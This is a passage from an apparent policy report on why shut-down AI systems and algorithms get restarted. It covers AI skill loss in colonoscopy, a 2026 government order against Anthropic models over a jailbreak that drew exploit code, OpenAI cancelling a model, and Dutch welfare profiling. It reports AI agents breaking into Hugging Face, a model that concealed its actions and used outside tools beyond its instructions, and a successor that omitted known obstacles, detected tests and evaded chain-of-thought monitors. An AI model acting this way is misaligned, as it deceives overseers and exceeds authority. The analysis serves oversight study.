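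The fall was also uneven. About two-thirds of it came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, the rate fell by 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large falls at the centres that started highest. In a later exchange of letters, they called their work hypothesis-generating.

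Later evidence has not confirmed the Polish study's result. In Japan, Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years at a centre where half the rooms had AI. When working without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others did not change significantly, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched more widely for evidence of clinicians losing skills after using AI and found direct evidence only in the Polish study.

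*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it. The letter attributes this to the AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. If that is right, switching the system off could help doctors find more invasive cancers, even as the overall detection rate fell.

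Budzyń and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from other fields, including research in which heavy automation weakened airline pilots' manual flying and an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. The mammogram result suggests lapses of attention, which could end soon after the AI is removed. The Polish centres never removed their system permanently, so their figures can't show how quickly unaided detection would recover after a full shutdown.

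### How dependence becomes pressure

The step from measured output, share prices, forecasts and detection rates to what professionals would demand is an inference.

Lost output is the simplest reason to want a tool back. For a programmer who is 6% slower without it, that reason is probably not strong. It is stronger for someone who has a deadline or whose pay depends on output. The public GitHub projects include a lot of volunteer work, so they are a milder test than, for example, military users' dependence on Anthropic's Claude.

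Lost skill can distort the decision to restart an AI system by making the system look more beneficial than it is. In Poland, after the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, which suggested that patients were better off with the system on. But the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they had the AI. If the AI caused that fall, using it created part of the need for it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same effect has inflated the benefit reported in randomised trials. A pooled analysis of 20 such trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. A hospital deciding whether to restart such a system should therefore compare the system's results with those from before it was introduced, as well as with recent ones.

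Employers can also make a shutdown harder by cutting staff, like the hospital in the earlier example that expected its regulator to give in. Suppose ten people handle 100 cases a week without AI, and AI raises what each can do by 25%. The employer lets two of them go, and the remaining eight still handle 100. If the AI is then shut down, those eight can handle only 80, even after relearning their old habits. The Italian studies provide little evidence about this, because few employers could have reorganised around a four-month-old product.

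Liability could push in the same direction. If hospitals treat AI assistance as normal care, a doctor who misses a growth while working without it may fear a lawsuit, and the trials would help the patient's lawyer. In a survey of 124 doctors at US veterans' hospitals, about three-quarters used the AI in more than 80% of routine colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The fear of liability should weaken if a regulator has ordered the shutdown, since the doctor then has no choice. A hospital that restarted a system with a known fault would also take on legal risk.

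Hospitals can prepare doctors to work without AI. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. They prefer the term "skill reallocation", because doctors who leave the spotting to the AI may get better at other parts of the examination. That is a fair point while the AI is running, but during a shutdown patients need the neglected skill, and a hospital that has kept it in practice can leave the system off for longer.

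### Does the pressure fade?

If people adapt, output should drop on the first day and then recover, but the trouble should get worse if they fall behind. Bonabi and colleagues published estimates for each week, compared with the last week before the block.

| Week | During the block | After ChatGPT returned |
|---|---|---|
| First | −7.9% | −1.3% |
| Second | −2.9% | −2.0% |
| Third | −0.7% | +0.6% |
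| Fourth | −7.4% | +5.8% |

The first three weeks look like adaptation, but output dipped in the fourth. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 points, so the dip may be noise, or it may reflect a holiday. Liberation Day, 25 April, fell on a Tuesday, and an adjustment for public holidays would miss any output lost because Italians also took the Monday off. The two-day collapse and recovery in the 2023 paper also fits adaptation, though it concerns only releases.

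There is also little sign of a backlog. If unfinished work had piled up, programmers should have produced more than usual once ChatGPT returned, but their output over the next four weeks was about normal. Open-source projects have few fixed deadlines, so the missing work could stay undone, but a hospital can't drop its waiting list in the same way.

A team can also build up a backlog while it adapts. Suppose a team starts out 20% short of the capacity it needs and halves the shortfall every four weeks. It is three working days behind after the first four weeks and ends up about six days behind. It needs help once, to clear a backlog of known size, and temporary staff or overtime could be enough. If the team never adapts, it is more than five weeks behind after six months, and the demand for a restart will keep growing until somebody hires more people or reduces the work.

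Beginners may adapt most slowly. Bonabi and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which learners who had practised with an AI model did significantly worse than a control group once they had to work without it. People who trained with the AI may have no older methods to return to, as experienced doctors or programmers do. As they make up more of a profession, the same shutdown will become more disruptive each year, even if the tool never improves.

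## Case reports: leading AI models and companies, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy's regulator stopped it. By 2026, a decision to stop or restart a leading model could involve the US president, the armed forces and companies preparing to go public. This section compares three disputes from that year and the failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, using the opening section's four questions: how long the stop lasted, what changed, who allowed the return, and whether anyone had resolved the original reason for the stop. Only two of the four cases involved a claim that an AI system was dangerous.

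### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards so that Anthropic could offer it to the public, and Mythos 5 has fewer so that selected partners could use it to defend computer networks.

Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national-security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to researchers at Amazon, the company's main cloud provider, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one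 case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Amazon engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on 12 June and that the models went offline within hours. On that timetable, officials had less than a day to check the report before acting.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government feared hostile actors could use a jailbreak to exploit the models for malicious purposes. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, traces officials' growing concern to Anthropic's own warning, earlier in the year, that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could turn into weapons. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, said Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he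 had created a cyber weapon".

Anthropic replied that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It warned that if the government applied the same standard to every company, nobody could release a new model. It later gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, at least eight, could write the same exploit demonstration. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smallest models Anthropic sells.

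Those were Anthropic's own tests, but the company had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He found no risks beyond those other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed, and told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to how the administration was deciding which companies' customers could have new models: "No law. No process. No oversight."

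The critics are more convincing about the bypass itself. The government never published a finding to counter the tests, and its own staff had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release. Still, an official who receives a report like Amazon's can't tell at once whether the problem is trivial. That uncertainty makes it reasonable to stop the model for a few days while specialists investigate, but nineteen days is harder to justify on those grounds.

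Officials restricted OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which weakens the claim that the government acted arbitrarily in the sense of singling out a company it disliked. The administration had quarrelled with Anthropic before, but on 26 June OpenAI limited its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, and said it did so at the administration's request. Officials had no settled procedure for restricting either company.

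### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic found that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

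It is less clear that the classifier made anyone safer. When it blocks a request, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. An attacker could still get that particular help from a weaker model, possibly in the same conversation. Either the bypass was never very dangerous, or the new classifier did little to reduce the danger. The technical fix therefore can't fully explain why the government let the models return.

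Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set up teams for shared research and supply computing power for government testing. Some of this continued work the company was already doing, and some might prevent another rushed order, but none of it fixed Fable 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than blocking one technique.

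Anthropic believes that nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June. If that is right, a restart condition that required the absence of any bypass would keep every leading model off permanently. A workable condition has to specify how serious a bypass must be to keep a model off.

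Anthropic has started drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's bypass would score low on added capability if Anthropic's tests are right. If officials and companies had agreed on a scale like this before June, they could have argued about the bypass's score instead of whose word to trust. The obvious weakness is that the companies drafting the scale have a stake in it, since their own models might one day be taken offline because of it.

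### Who got the models back, and who wanted them back

The two models returned in an unexpected order.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 (more safeguards) | Mythos 5 (fewer safeguards) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of cyber-defence partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations only |

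For five days, the government allowed the version with weaker safeguards while keeping the safer one off. This makes sense if officials were judging users as well as models. A jailbreak matters little when the user is an approved power company already entitled to the model's full abilities, while the public version depends on its safeguards. The approach also restored the model first to the people who could make the strongest case for needing it. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work had "yielded significant progress".

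Anthropic pressed hardest for Fable 5's return. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it had then applied to list its shares in a race with OpenAI. Bove points out that investors would have to consider the risk that the government could turn off the company's models at any time. Anthropic therefore had as much reason to placate the administration as to get Fable 5 back quickly, which may explain why its promises covered much more than the bypass. Stamos offered a national-security argument for the restart because he thought the order would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

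Customers had little time to become dependent on Fable 5, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. That probably made the shutdown easier to maintain than one imposed after a year of use.

Like Italy's regulator, the Commerce Department held authority over the restart throughout and had no revenue at stake, but it never published its terms for lifting the order, as the Italian regulator did. The available evidence suggests that it acted quickly on a small problem and then used the time to obtain wider concessions. Pressure from Anthropic may have shortened the shutdown, but the case for the shutdown was so weak that it is hard to call the return a failure to resist pressure.

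### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government and Anthropic had earlier disagreed over how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and on 26 February 2026 Amodei refused to allow this.

President Trump responded the next day by ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude, though he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' dealings with a company. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. A day later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and news organisations reported that American forces were still using Claude.

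Kim counted three shutdown mechanisms that failed within nine days. He treated moves in a contract dispute as attempts to switch off an AI system, although those moves had quite different aims.

| Move | What it aimed to stop | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refusal | Two uses of Claude | The Pentagon turned to another supplier |
| The president's order | Federal agencies' use of Claude | Military use continued during the permitted phase-out |
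| The supply-chain designation | Military contractors' use of Claude | Anthropic sued |

Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude to the military for everything except the two uses, and offered to help with a smooth change to another provider. The president wanted to get rid of Anthropic as a supplier, so OpenAI's arrival was part of his aim. The forces that used Claude against Iran did so within the six months he had allowed them. None of these people had found a fault in Claude, so a restart could not have brought back a hazard.

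Kim's argument applies best to Anthropic's refusal, but only if another supplier then helped the Pentagon with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its agreement also excluded domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Critics doubted that the wording would bind the Pentagon. Because the work is classified, outsiders can't tell who was right or whether the uses Anthropic objected to went ahead.

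The dispute does offer evidence of how much the military depended on Claude. A president angry enough with a supplier to ban it from the whole government still let the armed forces keep using its product for six months. If engineers had instead found a dangerous fault in Claude that week, the military would have relied on it just as heavily, and commanders about to begin an air campaign would have had a strong reason to ask for an exemption. But the military might also have phased it out much faster, because a dangerous fault is a better reason to hurry than a disagreement over terms. The six-month phase-out shows how long the government thought it could take, which may be much longer than it needed.

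The courts then split over the government's measures. In late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the president's order and the designation while the case continued, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law. O'Brien reported that the litigation was still unresolved in late June. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, a week after the original six months ran out. Other federal agencies had been among the organisations that received Mythos 5 in June.

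Judge Lin's ruling suggests that an AI system could be restarted for reasons unrelated to safety. A court reviewing a shutdown decides whether officials had the legal power to order it and used that power properly, without testing the system itself. A regulator that stopped a dangerous model for a good reason could therefore lose in court because it followed the wrong procedure, and the model could lawfully return with its fault unfixed. A judge could also leave an ill-founded order in place because the statute gives officials wide discretion.

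### OpenAI's cautious summer

OpenAI stopped or slowed several pieces of work in the summer of 2026, while preparing for its own share listing. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused training new models for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had learned of the break-in a week after it happened. It used the pause to add monitoring of its agents and better isolate its test environments. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack, and it has never publicly named that model.

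In August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By OpenAI's definition, such a model may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue without slowing down.

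OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, four weeks after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, while OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The extra testing had not removed the hazard, and OpenAI had concluded that the model reached the critical threshold. It openly chose to release the model anyway and restrict who could use the dangerous abilities, so the public depends on how well those controls work.

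### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further with the next version. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra hid the truth about what it had and had not done during a task, and that it went beyond its instructions without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools and services. OpenAI's researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor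 on tests of both problems.

These faults are especially troublesome in an agent that works for hours without supervision. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 to improve most at this kind of work. When an agent exceeds its authority, an honest report gives the user a chance to repair the damage, but the user may never learn of the damage if the agent conceals what it did.

OpenAI chose a relatively easy moment to stop. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna had followed the week before, so customers had recent alternatives. Nobody outside the company and its testers had used GPT-6.1, so no outside business depended on it and no members of the public had grown attached to it. Giving up a launch that it could have announced at its developer conference the next day was a real loss for the company, but a far smaller one than withdrawing a model that millions of people use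 every day.

### Did GPT-6.2 pass the tests that GPT-6.1 failed?

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety account of two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The baseline for these findings is GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model OpenAI had released, not the cancelled one.

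| | GPT-6.1 Astra (cancelled) | GPT-6.2 Astra (released) |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within its instructions | Worse than GPT-6 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |
| Reporting honestly on its work | Worse than GPT-6 Astra | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles |

On the first problem, GPT-6.2 seems to have recovered to roughly its predecessor's level. The similarity was clearest on tests of agentic work, where a model might exceed its authority. But it was reported only for "most" tests, so there may be exceptions.

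The second problem looks unresolved. A model misleads the user about its work when it finishes a report without mentioning an obstacle it knows about, and GPT-6.2 did this more often than GPT-6 Astra. Leaving something out is milder than lying about an action, and the decline may have been smaller than GPT-6.1's. The public description of the September decision, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", doesn't define the bar. If a new model had to be no worse than the last one, GPT-6.2 missed the bar on this measure, but it may have passed if OpenAI allowed a small decline.

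GPT-6.2's scores may also overstate how well it behaves. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Mowshowitz therefore argues that equal scores on such tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. He already considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned, so he is not much reassured that GPT-6.2 Astra matches it.

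OpenAI added closer monitoring and what it called its strongest safeguards yet. It may reasonably have decided that these outweighed a small decline in candour and that the benefits justified the remaining risk. That judgement would have been easier to assess if the company had said in September what score a successor needed. Without a required score, OpenAI was free to decide in November that the new model was good enough, while rivals were gaining on it and a share listing was expected.

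GPT-6.1 Terra, which shares a version number with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, had arrived even sooner. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers Terra and includes tests of whether it respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. Whether Terra is a restart of the cancelled model depends on whether it has the same faults, not on the version number alone.

### Altman's five days

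In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reversed its decision within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and nobody could overrule it. This simple legal position makes the case useful, but only as an analogy, because it involved a person and not a model.

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back under a mostly new board.

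The share sale that *Second Thoughts* blames for the reversal was a powerful motive. It doesn't explain why so few people outside the company defended the board, or why Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part.

The reader who replied to that essay by blaming the board's silence has the better explanation. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example at the time. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive that weekend, wrote publicly that it had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. About six months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, gave examples. She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.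 If employees had heard these examples on the first day, they might have dismissed them, but they could at least have weighed them against the money.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and in March 2024 attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It also concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. If that is right, his return was not a failure to contain a danger, though the old board would presumably disagree. The review's conclusion calls for caution because the people who commissioned it had gained their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back.

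Unlike a stopped model, Altman could also negotiate and post messages, and he had a new employer waiting. But the board gave in partly because the staff could leave and rebuild the company's work at Microsoft, which would have left the board in control of an empty organisation. A safety committee inside an AI company could face the same problem. It may have the formal power to keep a model off, but it can't run the company if the engineers and the main investor leave, and the engineers might then build a similar model elsewhere.

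### The four cases side by side

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | GPT-6.1 Astra | Sam Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long did the stop last? | 19 days for the public version | Military use continued during a phase-out | A successor arrived after about seven weeks | Less than five days |
| What changed? | A new classifier, and promises to the government | The supplier, for some work | A new model with stronger safeguards | Most of the board |
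| Who decided on the return? | The Commerce Department | No return by September, though a judge had suspended parts of the ban | OpenAI | The board, under threat of mass resignation |
| Was the original reason resolved? | The named bypass, yes; the general risk of jailbreaks, no | No, but nobody had found a hazard | Apparently on scope; doubtful on honest reporting | Disputed, because the board never explained it properly |

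The durations seem to fit the idea that a stop lasts longer when the people who ordered it explain why. OpenAI named two faults and held back GPT-6.1, the Commerce Department gave few details and relented after 19 days, and Altman's board explained almost nothing and saw its decision reversed in less than a week. But the pattern is weak evidence because the cases differ in many other ways. OpenAI stopped a model that nobody was using, the Commerce Department had a weak case however well it explained it, and Altman's board faced colleagues who could leave. Any one of these differences could explain why some stops lasted longer than others.

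Investors' influence is just as hard to isolate. The prospect of a share listing gave Anthropic a reason to get Fable 5 back and may have made it more willing to accept the government's terms. But OpenAI was also preparing a listing when it delayed one model and cancelled another, so commercial pressure doesn't always favour release. A company about to sell shares has good reason to fear a scandal over an agent that lies to customers. That fear should fade once the shares are sold and the model is earning money, and withdrawing the model would then be harder.

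People also used national security to argue both for and against restricting AI models. Officials cited security when they stopped Fable 5, Stamos cited competition with China when he attacked the order, and the Pentagon cited military need when it demanded wider use of Claude. Because people can defend almost any decision about a powerful model this way, an official who hears "national security" should ask for the specific harm and the evidence for it.

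These four cases show that a government can take a leading model offline worldwide in an evening, that a company can cancel a finished model on safety grounds in the middle of a commercial race, and that a board with undisputed legal authority can lose control of its own decision in days. They can't show how often shutdowns fail. Even if four randomly chosen shutdowns had all ended in unjustified restarts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to 100%. These four were also not chosen at random, and are well known because powerful people fought over them. By contrast, the press gave only a sentence to OpenAI's unnamed model, which went offline after the Hugging Face attack with no reported campaign to bring it back.

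The most important case for reactivation resistance is one in which a widely used system has a serious, proven fault and the people in charge have to keep it off for months. None of the four cases fits that description. Fable 5 had a minor fault and almost no established users, GPT-6.1 had serious faults but no customers, and the Pentagon depended on a model that nobody had found to be faulty. The four cases therefore offer little evidence of whether an organisation facing all of these difficulties at once could keep a system off.

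## Records of cancelled public algorithms, facial recognition bans and halted robotaxis

Researchers have compiled lists of cases less famous than the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-6.1. Most involve software that public agencies used to score benefit claimants, allocate care or predict crime. These lists are less selective than single stories and give a good idea of why organisations stop using algorithms, but they give much less information about whether organisations later start using them again.

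### Two collections of cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports and official documents by keyword. Just over half of the cases involved policing or the courts. Agencies had already put 31 of the systems into use. Eighteen entries were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition that the local police may never have used.

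The most common reasons for stopping were as follows, and a single case could have several:

| Reason | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The government doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The government worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| An official review criticised it | 12 |

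An agency that thinks a tool doesn't work has little reason to want it back, so the more relevant cases are those where outsiders forced an agency to give up a tool it still wanted. The 19 legal actions consist of nine bans passed by city councils and ten challenges in court or through official complaints, eight of which had succeeded.

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud for two years despite known errors, and some of those people lost their homes or went bankrupt. The agency stopped under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. In 2017 the state legislature then passed a law requiring people, rather than software, to make the fraud assessments. This is an unusually firm way to keep a system off, because a later director who wanted to restart the software would first have to persuade legislators.

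Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had led to what they call abandonment. They drew their cases from earlier research, three databases of AI incidents and conversations with experts, then kept those with enough public documentation for a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes. This is a sensible way to learn how campaigns unfold, but cases chosen this way can't show how often campaigns succeed.

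Most of the organisations gave up their algorithms by choice. Courts could force the others to, but only after years of work. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to reach a settlement.

Johnson and colleagues also found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms embedded in a bureaucracy. After courts ruled against software that decided who was eligible for care, officials scrambled to train human assessors. An official would be most tempted to ask for the software back during that scramble, if only for a few months. The researchers recommend planning and paying for a back-up before anyone needs it, and the same advice about substitutes follows from the earlier cost model.

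Neither team systematically checked whether the systems returned to use. Redden and colleagues finished their main research in September 2020, only months after some of the cancellations. They advise officials to ask at what stage an earlier system was cancelled and how long it ran after people raised concerns, but not whether it was later brought back. The timelines in the other study mostly end when an organisation abandons the algorithm.

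Johnson and colleagues describe what they call reincarnation, with the crime-prediction company PredPol as their main example. Palo Alto and Los Angeles stopped using its software, but public records showed that it had contracts with dozens of other American cities. The company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 another police supplier, SoundThinking, acquired some of its intellectual property and kept versions of the software going. Los Angeles's own shutdown may have held, and the city had no power over what PredPol sold elsewhere. But the study counts an algorithm as abandoned if even one customer drops it, so an "abandoned" algorithm in this collection may still be on sale.

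### Dutch welfare-fraud profiling

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined personal data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials had run it as a "pilot" since 2008, years before a law specifically covered it. In February 2020, The Hague District Court struck that law down. According to the court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", so the law did not justify its intrusion into private life.

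Giving up SyRI should have been easy for the government because it had few results to lose. DutchNews.nl (2019) had cited a newspaper report that it was unclear whether the system had found any fraud in four of the areas where officials had used it.

Officials carried on with something very similar anyway. For *The Algorithm Addiction*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent a freedom-of-information request to the city of Utrecht, which replied that it predicted welfare fraud in Overvecht, a poor neighbourhood, but not across the whole city. The documents led reporters to dozens of low-income neighbourhoods where a group of ministries and agencies was linking residents' data. The risk indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The national benefits authorities chose suspicious addresses using an algorithm from the childcare benefits scandal, in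 which the state had falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud.

The groups that had won the court case regarded these projects as SyRI with slight changes. If they are right, the system came back without a vote and without a fix for the fault the court had identified. The ruling had removed only one legal instrument, and the agencies still had the data, the staff and the task of finding fraud. Carola Schouten, the responsible minister, defended the need to check benefit claims but announced an external review of the group's methods.

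A later law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, took effect on 1 March 2025. It lets public bodies, and in some cases banks, share information about people within four existing partnerships. Critics had nicknamed an early version "Super SyRI". According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, people also called it the Big Brother law.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) states a different purpose for the law, which is to fight organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets, and does not mention welfare fraud. Parliament had also amended the bill heavily. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, concluded that the changes largely met its requirements, according to PrivacyWeb's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs) deel 1*.

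Under SyRI, people couldn't find out how the state was profiling them or challenge the result. Sources conflict on whether the new law brings this problem back. Computable reports that people receive a notice when the partners exchange their data. But the SyRI coalition, made up of the groups from the court case, wrote in *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), a letter to the Dutch Senate, that people would not be told and that any one partner could block a request to see the data. The coalition also objected that ministers could create new partnerships by decree in urgent cases and seek a proper law afterwards. With SyRI, too, the practice began years before the law.

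The new law is therefore plausibly SyRI's successor, but this is unproven. The neighbourhood projects are stronger evidence of a failed shutdown, because they had the same purpose as SyRI, used similar methods and continued without any public decision.

### Facial recognition in New Orleans, Virginia and San Francisco

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, after the police admitted hiding their use of it from the city council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group that campaigned to keep the ban. The ban lasted about 19 months.

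Rising violent crime weakened support for New Orleans's facial recognition ban. Dave (2022) reported that homicides had risen 67% over two years compared with the two years before, that the police superintendent was asking the council for a repeal, and that companies developing the technology were lobbying more. By July 2022, killings had reached numbers last seen in the mid-2000s (Insurance Journal, 2022), and the council voted 4–2 to loosen the ban.

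Nobody knew whether facial recognition reduced crime, which weakened the argument for repeal. During the three-hour debate, council member Lesli Harris told the police that they had "no data" to show that it worked, WWL-TV reported. The ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, said that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted this. Murders in New Orleans fell steeply from 2023, but they also fell across the country, so there would need to be better evidence to credit the repeal.

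The council allowed facial recognition again, but with new limits. Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022) reports that police would need a judge's approval and could use the software only to investigate 39 violent crimes. Requiring a judge's approval makes secret use harder, which addresses part of the original complaint. It does much less about racial bias in the software, which opponents had also raised.

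The police didn't keep to even these looser rules. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, had put more than 200 facial recognition cameras on private homes and businesses, and it sent officers live alerts when the cameras matched a face to a list. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, calls the police's use of these alerts a clear violation of the 2022 ordinance, which allowed searches only in specific cases. The alerts had recently stopped by July 2025, when the council was considering an ordinance to authorise them. Agaro was writing for EPIC, which opposed the plan, but as in the Dutch case, officials used the technology first and sought permission after somebody had found out.

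A ban on police software is hard to apply to a private network like this one, because somebody else owned the cameras and sent the police the results. The police didn't need to buy anything or run a search themselves. A ban that also covers information from other people's systems would close this gap, but the council would still need a way to find out when officers were receiving it.

Virginia reversed its ban faster and more openly. A 2021 law barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it, and a new law authorised it from July 2022, one year after the ban began. Police could use only software that had scored at least 98% accuracy in federal tests, and could not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. These conditions address real worries about mistaken arrests, but they would have been more convincing as restart conditions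 if legislators had written them into the ban, before the pressure over crime grew.

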